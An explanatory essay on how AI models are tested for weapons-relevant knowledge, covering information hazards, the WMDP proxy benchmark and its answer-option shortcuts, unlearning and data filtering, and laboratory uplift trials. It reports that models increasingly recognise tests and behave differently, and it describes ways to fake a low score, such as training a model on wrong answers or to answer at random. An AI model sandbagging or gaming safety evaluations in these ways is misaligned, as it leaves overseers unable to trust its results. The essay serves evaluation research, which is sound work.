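# Measuring dangerous knowledge in AI models without publishing it

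## Why can a test of dangerous knowledge be dangerous itself?

Companies that build large AI models and some government institutes test these models for knowledge that could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. Researchers mostly call these tests "dangerous capability evaluations"; a shorter name is "hazard evaluations". Many work like a written exam. Specialists write questions, the model answers them, and a person or another program marks the answers against a key. Developers then use the results to decide whether to release the model and what protections it needs.

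Anyone who tests directly whether a model has dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about weapons, has to write down the correct answers to mark the model's. Publishing the test may then teach that knowledge to people who lacked it, but if the test stays secret, everyone else has to trust its owner's report of the results.

### One question about bread

An imaginary baking test includes this question: "A pure rye loaf, raised with baker's yeast, has been baked for the full time but is still gummy inside. What one change is most likely to fix it?" The answer in the key is to replace the yeast with a sourdough starter, because the acid in the starter slows the enzymes that would otherwise break down the starch as the loaf heats up. The marker gives one point for acidity, one for the enzymes, and none for "Bake it for longer", which many beginners would try.

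Now let the subject be a weapon, and suppose that somebody with bad intentions gets hold of the test one part at a time.

A test question can give away useful information even without its answer. A reader who has never baked rye can infer from an expert's question about the gummy crumb that beginners probably fail there, and can look out for it. Test writers often start from a threat model, an account of how an attack might unfold and where an AI model could help, and several hundred questions written that way come close to listing the obstacles an attacker would face. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, recommends publishing one example question with the hazardous detail removed (the name of the virus, say) and sharing full threat models only among trusted experts. Li, Pan and colleagues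 (2024) held in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which presents a public set of stand-in questions, that some areas of biology should not appear in an open test even as topics.

The obvious danger is the answer key. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) pointed out that publishing questions on bioterrorism with their correct answers would amount to a public "FAQ" on the subject. Although much of the content may already be in journals and textbooks, the key saves an attacker the work of finding the relevant pieces and guessing which of several conflicting sources to trust. A detailed marking scheme is even more useful to an attacker because it also lists plausible answers that do not work.

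The transcript, the full record of what the tester typed and what the model wrote back, can also be dangerous. On the rye question, a strong model might give much more detail than the answer key, including quantities, timings and a substitute for a missing ingredient. A similar response to a weapons question would be a worked answer, possibly better than the one the experts wrote. The transcript also records the wording that got the model to respond. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement by AI researchers, warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

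Even a table of scores can help an attacker, because it shows which model to use for which topic. A high score is of little use to him if the model is a well-guarded commercial system, but if the model has weak protections, the score identifies it as a good choice. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises against drawing undue attention to models that are good at producing harmful information and poorly protected.

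### Information hazards

The standard term for this kind of risk, "information hazard", comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside false information, which can also do harm. He sorted the hazards by how the information spreads, and three of his types apply directly to tests.

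A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough for a capable team to work out the rest, and sometimes just knowing that somebody else has succeeded helps them. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a particularly potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public.

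In a weapons test, the answer key and the transcript are mainly data hazards. The question and the score are mainly attention hazards, though a high score can also be an idea hazard because it shows that a model can do the task.

Publishing information can help an adversary even if all of it was already public. Bostrom argued that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and faces an enormous search for the ones likely to work, so anything that narrows the search helps him. This risk, called an attention hazard, is contested because a natural defence of publishing almost anything is that it is already on the internet. A hazard evaluation carries this risk because it focuses on the defenders' own worst weaknesses, and the better it does that, the more useful its conclusions are to an adversary.

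That argument alone is too broad to determine what should be published, because nearly any fact about disease could help somebody do harm. Bostrom was explicit that he was cataloguing the harms, not weighing them against the benefits of knowledge. People who make publishing decisions need a narrower category. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), written at the research organisation RAND, starts from Bostrom's definition and singles out the "information hazard of concern", which it defines as information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security on a broad scale. An ordinary virology textbook is an information hazard under Bostrom's definition but would rarely meet RAND's narrower one.

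Hiding information can also be dangerous, because it can draw attention to what is hidden. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An adversary who notices that someone is concealing an idea may infer that it is valuable and work harder on it. Biologists were soon debating this problem over two papers on bird flu. A blacked-out word in a published test question can have the same effect if the rest of the sentence shows what sort of thing is missing.

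### What the tests measure, and what gets in the way

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed method of scoring, so many models can take the same test. The questions may be multiple choice or open-ended. For open-ended questions, the grader needs a rubric, which is a written list of what earns points. Another AI model often does the grading, so it's quick to repeat a benchmark on every new version of a model. Computer scientists usually post the questions and answers for anyone to use, which is a problem when the topic is weapons.

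In red-teaming, experts try to draw harmful behaviour or knowledge out of a model by any route they can think of, including following up on partial answers. They can find things that no fixed list of questions would reach, but their findings may vary between teams and from day to day. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It comes closest to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm, but it requires recruiting and supervising participants.

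All of these methods have to account for refusals, where a model declines to answer, usually because its developer trained it to. Refusals can hide a model's knowledge. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 45% if refusals count as errors and 75% if they are excluded. The lower score is closer to what an ordinary user would get, while the higher one is a better measure of the model's knowledge. Even the higher score may be inaccurate, because the refused questions are unlikely to be a random sample of the test.

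SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's model before its release in November 2026. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, tested one version with its biological filters switched off and another with no biological safeguards at all. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of hard questions from research and laboratory work, the version with its filters off scored about 61%, against a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. That figure excludes refused questions, and SecureBio warns that it does not describe the help available to the public, whose version has full safeguards. Testers can separate knowledge from refusal in this way only if the developer gives them versions with safeguards removed.

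Models may also hold back without openly refusing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently than in ordinary use.

Contamination usually has the opposite effect and inflates the score. If the rye question and its key are on the web, they may end up in the training data of the next model, which can then recite the answer without being any better at baking. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, adds that a model with internet access may look up the answers during the exam. The network's remedy is to keep the questions, the answers or both private. NIST, the US standards agency, has built a testing programme on that principle, using test data that models have not seen before, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches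 AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that handle images as well as text, so its secrecy protects the measurement and has nothing to do with weapons.

A model that has memorised the published answer key to a weapons test has learned the dangerous facts in it. This contamination makes the score overstate what the model knows beyond the test, but publication has also made the model somewhat more dangerous.

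Developers go to this trouble because decisions depend on the results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, describe hazard evaluations as a key component of companies' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Usually, if a model shows a certain level of dangerous ability, the company must add stronger protections before release. Applying the strongest protections to every model would avoid the need for a test, but filters that stop a would-be attacker also stop some legitimate biologists. According to Bricman, underestimating the risk makes it easier for bad actors to turn the technology into a weapon, while overestimating it throws away beneficial uses. Developers often cannot reverse a bad decision about an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

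### What a secret test costs

The case for secrecy looks strong so far, but outsiders can't repeat a secret test, compare its results with those of another test or find its mistakes.

Evaluations are likely to contain mistakes because the field is young. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Corrections from outsiders are therefore very valuable, but published reports often give too little information for outsiders to find the mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers frequently leave out basic details of method. Companies also sometimes change public benchmarks. OpenAI, for instance, turned the multiple-choice questions of one biology benchmark into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change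 may well be an improvement, but readers who do not know exactly what changed cannot compare the new score with anyone else's.

The owner of the test may also have a stake in the result. A company that wants to launch a model next month would rather not learn that its safeguards need three more months of work. It can get a convenient result without falsifying anything, by testing only the version with safeguards switched on or by stopping a little early when trying to draw out the model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues cite misconduct by interested parties in other industries: Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, tobacco companies paid for flawed research, and Merck obscured worrying data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases are analogies, not evidence about AI companies. Volkswagen's case also complicates the argument for openness, because the test procedure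 was public and its cars detected it and reduced their emissions while it ran. Independent measurements on the road revealed the manipulation.

Outside testing of AI models depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators can often only question a model and read its replies, and that they get only days to do so. Two groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The likely result is false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that the tests miss. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company as assessors. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers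 worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that this fell far short of the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### Four criteria

Any way of running these tests has to meet four requirements, and changes that help with one often make another harder to meet.

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) borrows two questions from the discussion of laboratory papers: what did the experiment measure, and what claims does that support? A model that picks "sourdough starter" from four options may have chosen it by elimination, and a person given the right answer may still bake a bad loaf.

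How safe test material is to release depends on how much it would help an attacker beyond what he could easily find already. The question, the answer key, the transcript and the score each need a separate judgment. Release includes leaks as well as deliberate publication. Making a question vaguer usually makes it safer, but also tends to make it a worse measure of what a model knows.

Checkability is how well a competent person with no tie to the test's owner could confirm or refute the result. Rerunning the whole test is a better check than inspecting it under a confidentiality agreement, which is much better than reading a paragraph about it in a company's report.

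Testing for dangerous knowledge takes money and experts' time, and it can cause delays. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on 3,668 multiple-choice questions that they could publish, or roughly $55 each. Keeping questions secret also requires secure systems, vetted staff and new questions whenever the old ones leak. These demands affect who can do the checking. NAAIMES says that outside evaluators are often short of resources, and leaves open which parts of good practice they should put first.

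## Can harmless questions stand in for dangerous ones?

A proxy question is one that experts consider safe to publish and expect to indicate whether a model has knowledge too dangerous to ask about openly. If proxy questions work, they avoid most of the drawbacks of secrecy, because anyone can run the test and look for its mistakes. The best-known set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in March 2024. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry.

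The team was also working on "unlearning", which means removing selected knowledge from a model after training, and researchers outside the big companies had no public test of whether it had worked. WMDP therefore serves both as a measure of dangerous knowledge and as a score that unlearning methods try to lower, and some of its problems come from combining these uses.

### From threat models to questions

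Academics and technical consultants began with threat models that set out the stages of an attack in each field. In biology, these run from the first idea, through rounds of design, building and testing, to release. In cybersecurity they start with scouting a target and end with keeping control of its machines, and in chemistry they run from obtaining materials to deployment. The writers then drafted questions that an adversary might run into during such an attack. They deliberately covered some stages only lightly, most obviously the release of a pandemic agent. They also favoured knowledge mainly useful for attack, since a model that had unlearned safety procedures would be less useful to honest users.

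Li and colleagues sorted knowledge by hazard into green, yellow and red levels. Green is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do or that ransomware is a kind of malware. Red is knowledge that someone could use directly for mass harm, such as instructions for making smallpox or the ability to attack a power grid. Yellow lies between and includes expert virology and the reverse engineering of software. WMDP's questions are all yellow. This approach assumes that a model without yellow knowledge can do little at the red level, and that a developer can remove the yellow while leaving most of the green.

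The writers had three ways to get from a red topic to a yellow question. Suppose the red-level secret is a bakery's method for its prize rye loaf.

- A precursor is something a baker must learn first, such as how to keep a sourdough starter alive. In WMDP, published research on enhancing known pathogens is a precursor to developing new ones.
- A neighbour is a similar topic that stops short of the secret, such as the method for an ordinary spelt loaf. The chemistry writers used neighbours for especially sensitive subjects.
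- A component is one part of the secret method, such as when to let the steam out of the oven. A cyberweapon also has separate parts, and the writers could ask about each one alone.

Some of these are better evidence than others. A baker who can't keep a starter alive can't make the loaf without help, so failing on a precursor or a component counts strongly against knowing the secret. Failing on spelt only makes knowing it less likely. A baker who passes all three may still be unable to put the whole method together.

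At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Experts also flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it immediately. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those fields for sensitivity. Outside lawyers also helped the team check the set against US export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The experts who flagged questions relied on their own views of the risk, so a different panel might have flagged different questions.

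This screening makes the test safer but probably less valid, because it removes the questions closest to the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. In biology, it removed 122 questions, about one in eleven of those that would otherwise have been included.

### Two points from one model

Li and colleagues could use the 122 withheld questions to check whether the public questions are a good proxy. If they are, a model should do about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones.

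Li and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after unlearning. Their unlearning method retrains a few of the model's layers so that text on hazardous subjects produces large, meaningless internal signals that the later layers cannot use. The training also penalises changes in how the model processes ordinary text. On the public biology questions, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

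The experiment does rule out the possibility that unlearning erased what the public questions cover but left the more sensitive knowledge in place. This result was not guaranteed, because the method did not train on the questions themselves.

However, this is weak evidence that public scores track dangerous knowledge in general. There are only two data points, and a straight line fits any two points. Both come from the same model, so they cannot show whether a different model with 64% on the public set would get 64% or 45% on the withheld one. With 122 questions, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way, so the true scores could differ by a fair amount even if the measured ones are "similar". The same project also produced both sets of questions in the same format, so any flaw in the format would push both scores in the same direction.

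A bigger problem is that the unlearning is imprecise. Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B on parts of MMLU, a general exam covering dozens of subjects. Its college biology score fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%, but its introductory virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. Scores on an ordinary virology exam therefore fell along with scores on the withheld questions, so by the same reasoning that exam would qualify as a proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. The result may show only that the method damages everything near virology.

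A better check would test whether the public and withheld questions rank models in the same order, using twenty or thirty models of different sizes and training histories, most of them without any unlearning. Whoever holds the withheld questions could do this and publish only the scores. Chemistry and cybersecurity would need their own checks, since all 122 questions are about biology.

### Right answers without the question

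Multiple-choice tests on any subject can give away the answer in the wording of the options. Suppose the question about the gummy rye loaf came with these options: more salt; a hotter oven; a sourdough starter, because its acid slows the enzymes that break down the starch; less kneading. Someone who has never baked would probably pick the starter, perhaps without reading the question, because it is the only option that comes with a reason.

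*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that the answers to WMDP's biology questions can often be guessed from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three language models that saw the four options but not the question got between 50% and 55% right. The best of the three was trained on data from before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

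O'Brien and colleagues then removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly in this way, almost a third of the total, leaving a "robust" set of 868. Their figures imply that the three models would score between 27% and 34% on the rest, still without seeing the questions. That is much closer to chance, but it makes the new set look a little better than it is, because the researchers used the same three models' answers to decide what to remove.

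The correction makes a large difference to the scores. *Deep Ignorance* mainly tested whether a model trained without texts on dual-use biology would stay ignorant of the subject, so the team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without such texts. When shown the questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full biology set, about the same as the other three models had scored without seeing them. It got 73.3% on the 405 removed questions and only 43.2% on the other 868.

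Some of this guessing still requires knowledge of biology, though, because sometimes only one of the four options is a true statement, and it takes some biology to see which. The model trained with the strictest filter scored 49.1% on the 405 removed questions, 24 points below the unfiltered model. If the shortcuts depended on wording alone, taking biology out of the training data should have made much less difference. So the robust set probably excludes some fair questions as well as bad ones.

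A second format also avoids the problem, by never showing the model the options side by side. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, correct for the answer's length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions; the others depend on comparing options ("all of the above", for instance). The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

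The format even affected which safeguard looked better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with "circuit breaking", which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of unwanted topics. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better in the format without visible options. A developer who ran only one of the tests could have chosen either method, depending on which test it was.

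Newer tests are designed to make guessing harder. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first open-weight model, uses a molecular biology test in which each question has between four and ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Random guessing succeeds about once in fifteen tries with four statements and about once in a thousand with ten. However, a model that judges nine out of ten statements correctly gets the same mark as one that gets all ten wrong.

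### When a low score misleads

Li and colleagues claim that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They add that a high score does not necessarily mean a model is unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

The first half is plausible for a model that nobody has tampered with, since a model that doesn't know the precursors and components is unlikely to know the whole. It becomes less reliable once developers have a reason to want a low score.

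A developer who only wants a low score could train a model on the public questions with wrong answers marked as right. A score far below the 25% expected from guessing, such as 5%, would reveal this, because it means the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. Training the model to answer at random would be harder to notice. In both cases, the knowledge might still come out when someone asked in different words. A withheld set of questions would be a good way to catch this, because the developer could not have trained on it.

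Unlearning can lead to a milder version of the same thing without any intent to deceive. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues applied their method to another small model, then trained it further on cybersecurity texts, and its performance on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They note that the method changes only three layers and may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. This weakness may be acceptable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, since it can apply unlearning last and control any later training, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model.

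O'Brien and colleagues provide the clearest case of models that score alike but differ in what they know. Their filtered and circuit-broken models initially had broadly similar scores on the biology questions. The researchers then trained both kinds further on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores, while the filtered models did not improve. Even when the extra training used relevant biology papers, the filtered models resisted learning the material for up to 10,000 steps and some 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The first test scores did not reveal that the filtered models had never learned the material, while the circuit-broken models had only lost access to it.

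Scores can also change without a change in knowledge. The same team trained filtered models on biology documents that another AI model had rewritten to contain errors, hoping to make the filtered models even more ignorant. This often raised their scores instead. Since the errors could not have taught them the right answers, the researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and better at exploiting clues in the answer options.

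A low score is also weak evidence of how a model will perform when it can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues built another test of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. This matters particularly for a proxy, because its questions cover knowledge that is safe enough to publish and that an attacker could often find and paste in. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds limited help, since a person with the same search tool could read the abstract without it. That is a fair point for a single fact, but less convincing when the difficulty lies in connecting many facts.

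A low score can still be informative if other evidence supports it. To check that their filtered model was not simply bad at exams, O'Brien and colleagues trained it on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Its score on the robust questions rose only from 33.9% to 35.8%, and the unfiltered model gained about as much. Together with the filtered model's resistance to retraining, this makes real ignorance the best explanation for its low score. However, this is ignorance of what WMDP covers. The filter relied on a list of about 6,000 terms drawn from documents collected for WMDP, so the filter and the exam are based on the same idea of what is dangerous. The models were also small and far from the best of their time.

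So a reader needs to know why a model scored low. If the model is small and unaltered, or if its developer filtered the training data, the score means roughly what Li and colleagues say. If the developer suppressed the knowledge after training, the score describes the model only until someone trains it again.

### Where models stand now

The second half of the asymmetry, that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous, has held up better. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions in the original 2024 tests. If that score were enough to show that a model could guide someone to a biological weapon, GPT-4 could already have done so in 2023. Reporting its own chemistry results, Reflection AI similarly warns that high accuracy does not show that a model could help make a weapon. Part of any high score may also come from guessing based on shortcuts in the answer choices. Uplift trials test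 danger more directly.

But if only low scores on a test are informative, the test is useful only while some capable models score low, and few do on biology. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares an open model for programming with three others and gives margins of error, which many benchmark reports leave out.

| Model | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
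| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 64.7 | Li and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Code World Model | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |

The biology questions still set Code World Model apart from the other three open models, whose margins of error overlap. Amazon found even less difference among its own models. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), three Nova models scored between 82% and 84% on biology, equal to GPT-4 or barely above it.

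Benchmark researchers call this saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, stresses that a benchmark is saturated when the best systems' scores are close together, which can happen well below 100%. It cites a study that found high or very high saturation in twenty-nine of sixty widely used benchmarks. A saturated test can still be valid, but a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

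The chemistry section works better. Amazon's three models scored from 63% to 71%, and in November 2026 Reflection AI found scores from 58.6% to 78.2% across open models. With only 408 questions, the margins of error are more than four points either way, so the section can separate strong models from weak ones but can't rank models with similar scores.

Developers have responded by relying less on WMDP. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists it as one of seven tests of biological and chemical ability. Reflection AI kept the chemistry questions but judged biology with newer tests written by experts, including the Virology Capabilities Test. For the strongest models, WMDP-Bio is now mostly useful for checking whether filtering or unlearning has had an effect, and the 868-question version is the better choice for that.

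### Publishing the outline of a question

WMDP's published questions are all real ones that experts considered mild enough to release. A newer approach is to test models with sensitive prompts and publish only a cleaned-up record of each prompt. The benchmark in *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) takes this approach but is designed to measure something slightly different: how much sensitive detail a model gives away when asked indirectly.

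Experts wrote 24 scenarios in six areas of biomedical research, each with a different harmful aim. Each scenario has 20 differently worded prompts, for a total of 480. A program grades every response on four levels: refusal, general concepts, specific technical detail, and a complete workable procedure. A response that opens with a refusal but then supplies the details counts as disclosure. Two people independently graded 250 responses and agreed closely, and the program matched their final verdict 91% of the time.

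For public release, Zhu and colleagues replace the names of materials, quantities and other operational details with placeholders. A baking prompt, for example, might become "Explain how to correct [FAULT] in [TYPE OF LOAF], including [PROCESS DETAILS]." They plan to publish these outlines, the grading rules, the grading program and the overall results. Researchers who want the original prompts must apply, stating their purpose, their institution and how they will store the data. A response's grade can be public even when its text is not, and the rules for releasing the text depend on the grade. Most refusals and general concepts can be released after a routine check, technical detail may need redaction, and complete procedures stay out of the open release.

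This design separates current models far better than WMDP-Bio. Of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 gave away specific technical detail or worse in the smallest share of its responses, 9.2%, and Qwen 3.7 Max in the largest, 64.0%. Complete procedures made up less than 6% of every model's responses. The uncertainty is considerable because twenty wordings of one scenario are not twenty independent tests. Allowing for this, Zhu and colleagues put the true figure between about 3% and 17% for Claude Sonnet 5, and between 55% and 73% for Qwen 3.7 Max.

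However, the results measure how readily a model discloses information, so they do not replace a test of what it knows. The grading program looks for quantities, materials and ordered steps without checking whether they are correct, so a confident but useless answer can count as serious disclosure. A model that knows a great deal but reliably refuses to answer will score well. The scores also create an attention hazard, since they show which commercial systems disclose the most.

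Unlike with a fully secret test, outsiders can criticise the choice of scenarios, apply the grading program to their own data and recalculate the statistics from published grades. But without approved access, they cannot put the same prompts to a new model or tell whether the original prompt behind "[PROCESS DETAILS]" asked for something dangerous or for standard textbook material.

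## Do scores on harmless stand-ins predict real help to an attacker?

A stand-in can also be a task. Researchers ask people, or an AI system working alone, to do something harmless that needs the same skills as something dangerous. To learn whether a chatbot would help beginners make the bakery's prize rye loaf, they could give half of a group of beginners the chatbot, ask everyone to bake a spelt loaf, and count the edible loaves from each group. Nobody would have to write down how to make the rye.

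In cybersecurity, the usual task is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the player breaks into a purpose-built program or network to find a hidden piece of text. Biology also has tasks for AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory in which OpenAI's model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check its results.

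### From a spelt loaf to an attack

If a model scores well on a biology exam, concluding that it would help an attacker still requires several other assumptions, any of which may be false.

- The model's knowledge reaches the user. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.
- The user can act on the advice. Reading how dough should feel is different from feeling it.
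- Success at the harmless task carries over to the dangerous one, which may be harder or may need a skill that the harmless task leaves out.
- Separate skills add up to a whole project. An attacker would also have to get materials and equipment without attracting notice, and join up stages that researchers test one at a time.
- The participants resemble attackers, who may have more time, more determination or more training than paid volunteers.

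An exam tests none of these assumptions, but an uplift trial in a real laboratory tests whether people can get good advice from a model and act on it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models, and the staff who judged the results did not know which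 group each person was in.

Participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no method, and they had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The cell, DNA and virus tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was completing all three.

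Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and the biologists and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) surveyed for a companion study had also expected them.

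| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only (%) | With models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8 | 40.4 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The forecasters expected the models to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, and the result makes a gain that large unlikely. But they also expected the models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the interval. They were clearly wrong about how hard the work was for beginners, and may or may not have been wrong about the relative gain from using the models.

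Hong and colleagues' trial had low statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. The chance would have been 73% if the models had tripled the odds.

The individual tasks showed more signs of help. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five, most clearly in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Both P values come from one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit and are easier to pass than the usual two-sided tests. Excluding people who dropped out also weakens the protection against bias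 that random assignment gives.

Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the success rate with models was typically an estimated 1.42 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with none.

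Even a large benefit in the laboratory would be hard to convert into a probability of disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This estimate is a judgment, but it shows that they thought the risk depended heavily on things other than laboratory skill.

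### Why did the same models do so well on exams?

The models in the trial were capable by the standards of the time. Hong and colleagues chose them for their scores on biology benchmarks, including one on planning how to assemble DNA. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. One of METR's researchers helped run the trial.

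Beginners can get some of this ability from a model when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), another trial with novices, access to models raised accuracy on a collection of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The headline figure of "4.16×" is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The effect is still much clearer than any Hong and colleagues saw in the lab.

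The laboratory trial was small enough that it could easily have missed a doubling, which may explain part of the difference. But its size doesn't explain why about 95% of the people with models failed to complete the core tasks.

The trial offers some support for sceptics' long-standing prediction that beginners would lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a healthy culture looks like and how to handle it.

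Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, which built the Virology Capabilities Test. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, a skill people traditionally learn from a mentor. It gives less support to any suggestion that basic skills quickly lead to a finished project.

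The best evidence against a purely manual explanation comes from a step that requires no manual skill. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17. Of the 60 people with models who ordered materials, Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 as ordering the right ones. Only 12 of them went on to complete the task, so most appeared to have failed at the bench.

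Working for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this against the participants' notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Many participants had ordered the right pieces along with others, then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 had used a wrong combination and four more had used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a workable plan, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) instead of 12 in 56 (21%).

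The higher figure probably overstates how well the participants who failed would have done with a workable plan, because people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. And 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still didn't succeed. But much of the failure happened in the kind of work that a language model should be good at. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

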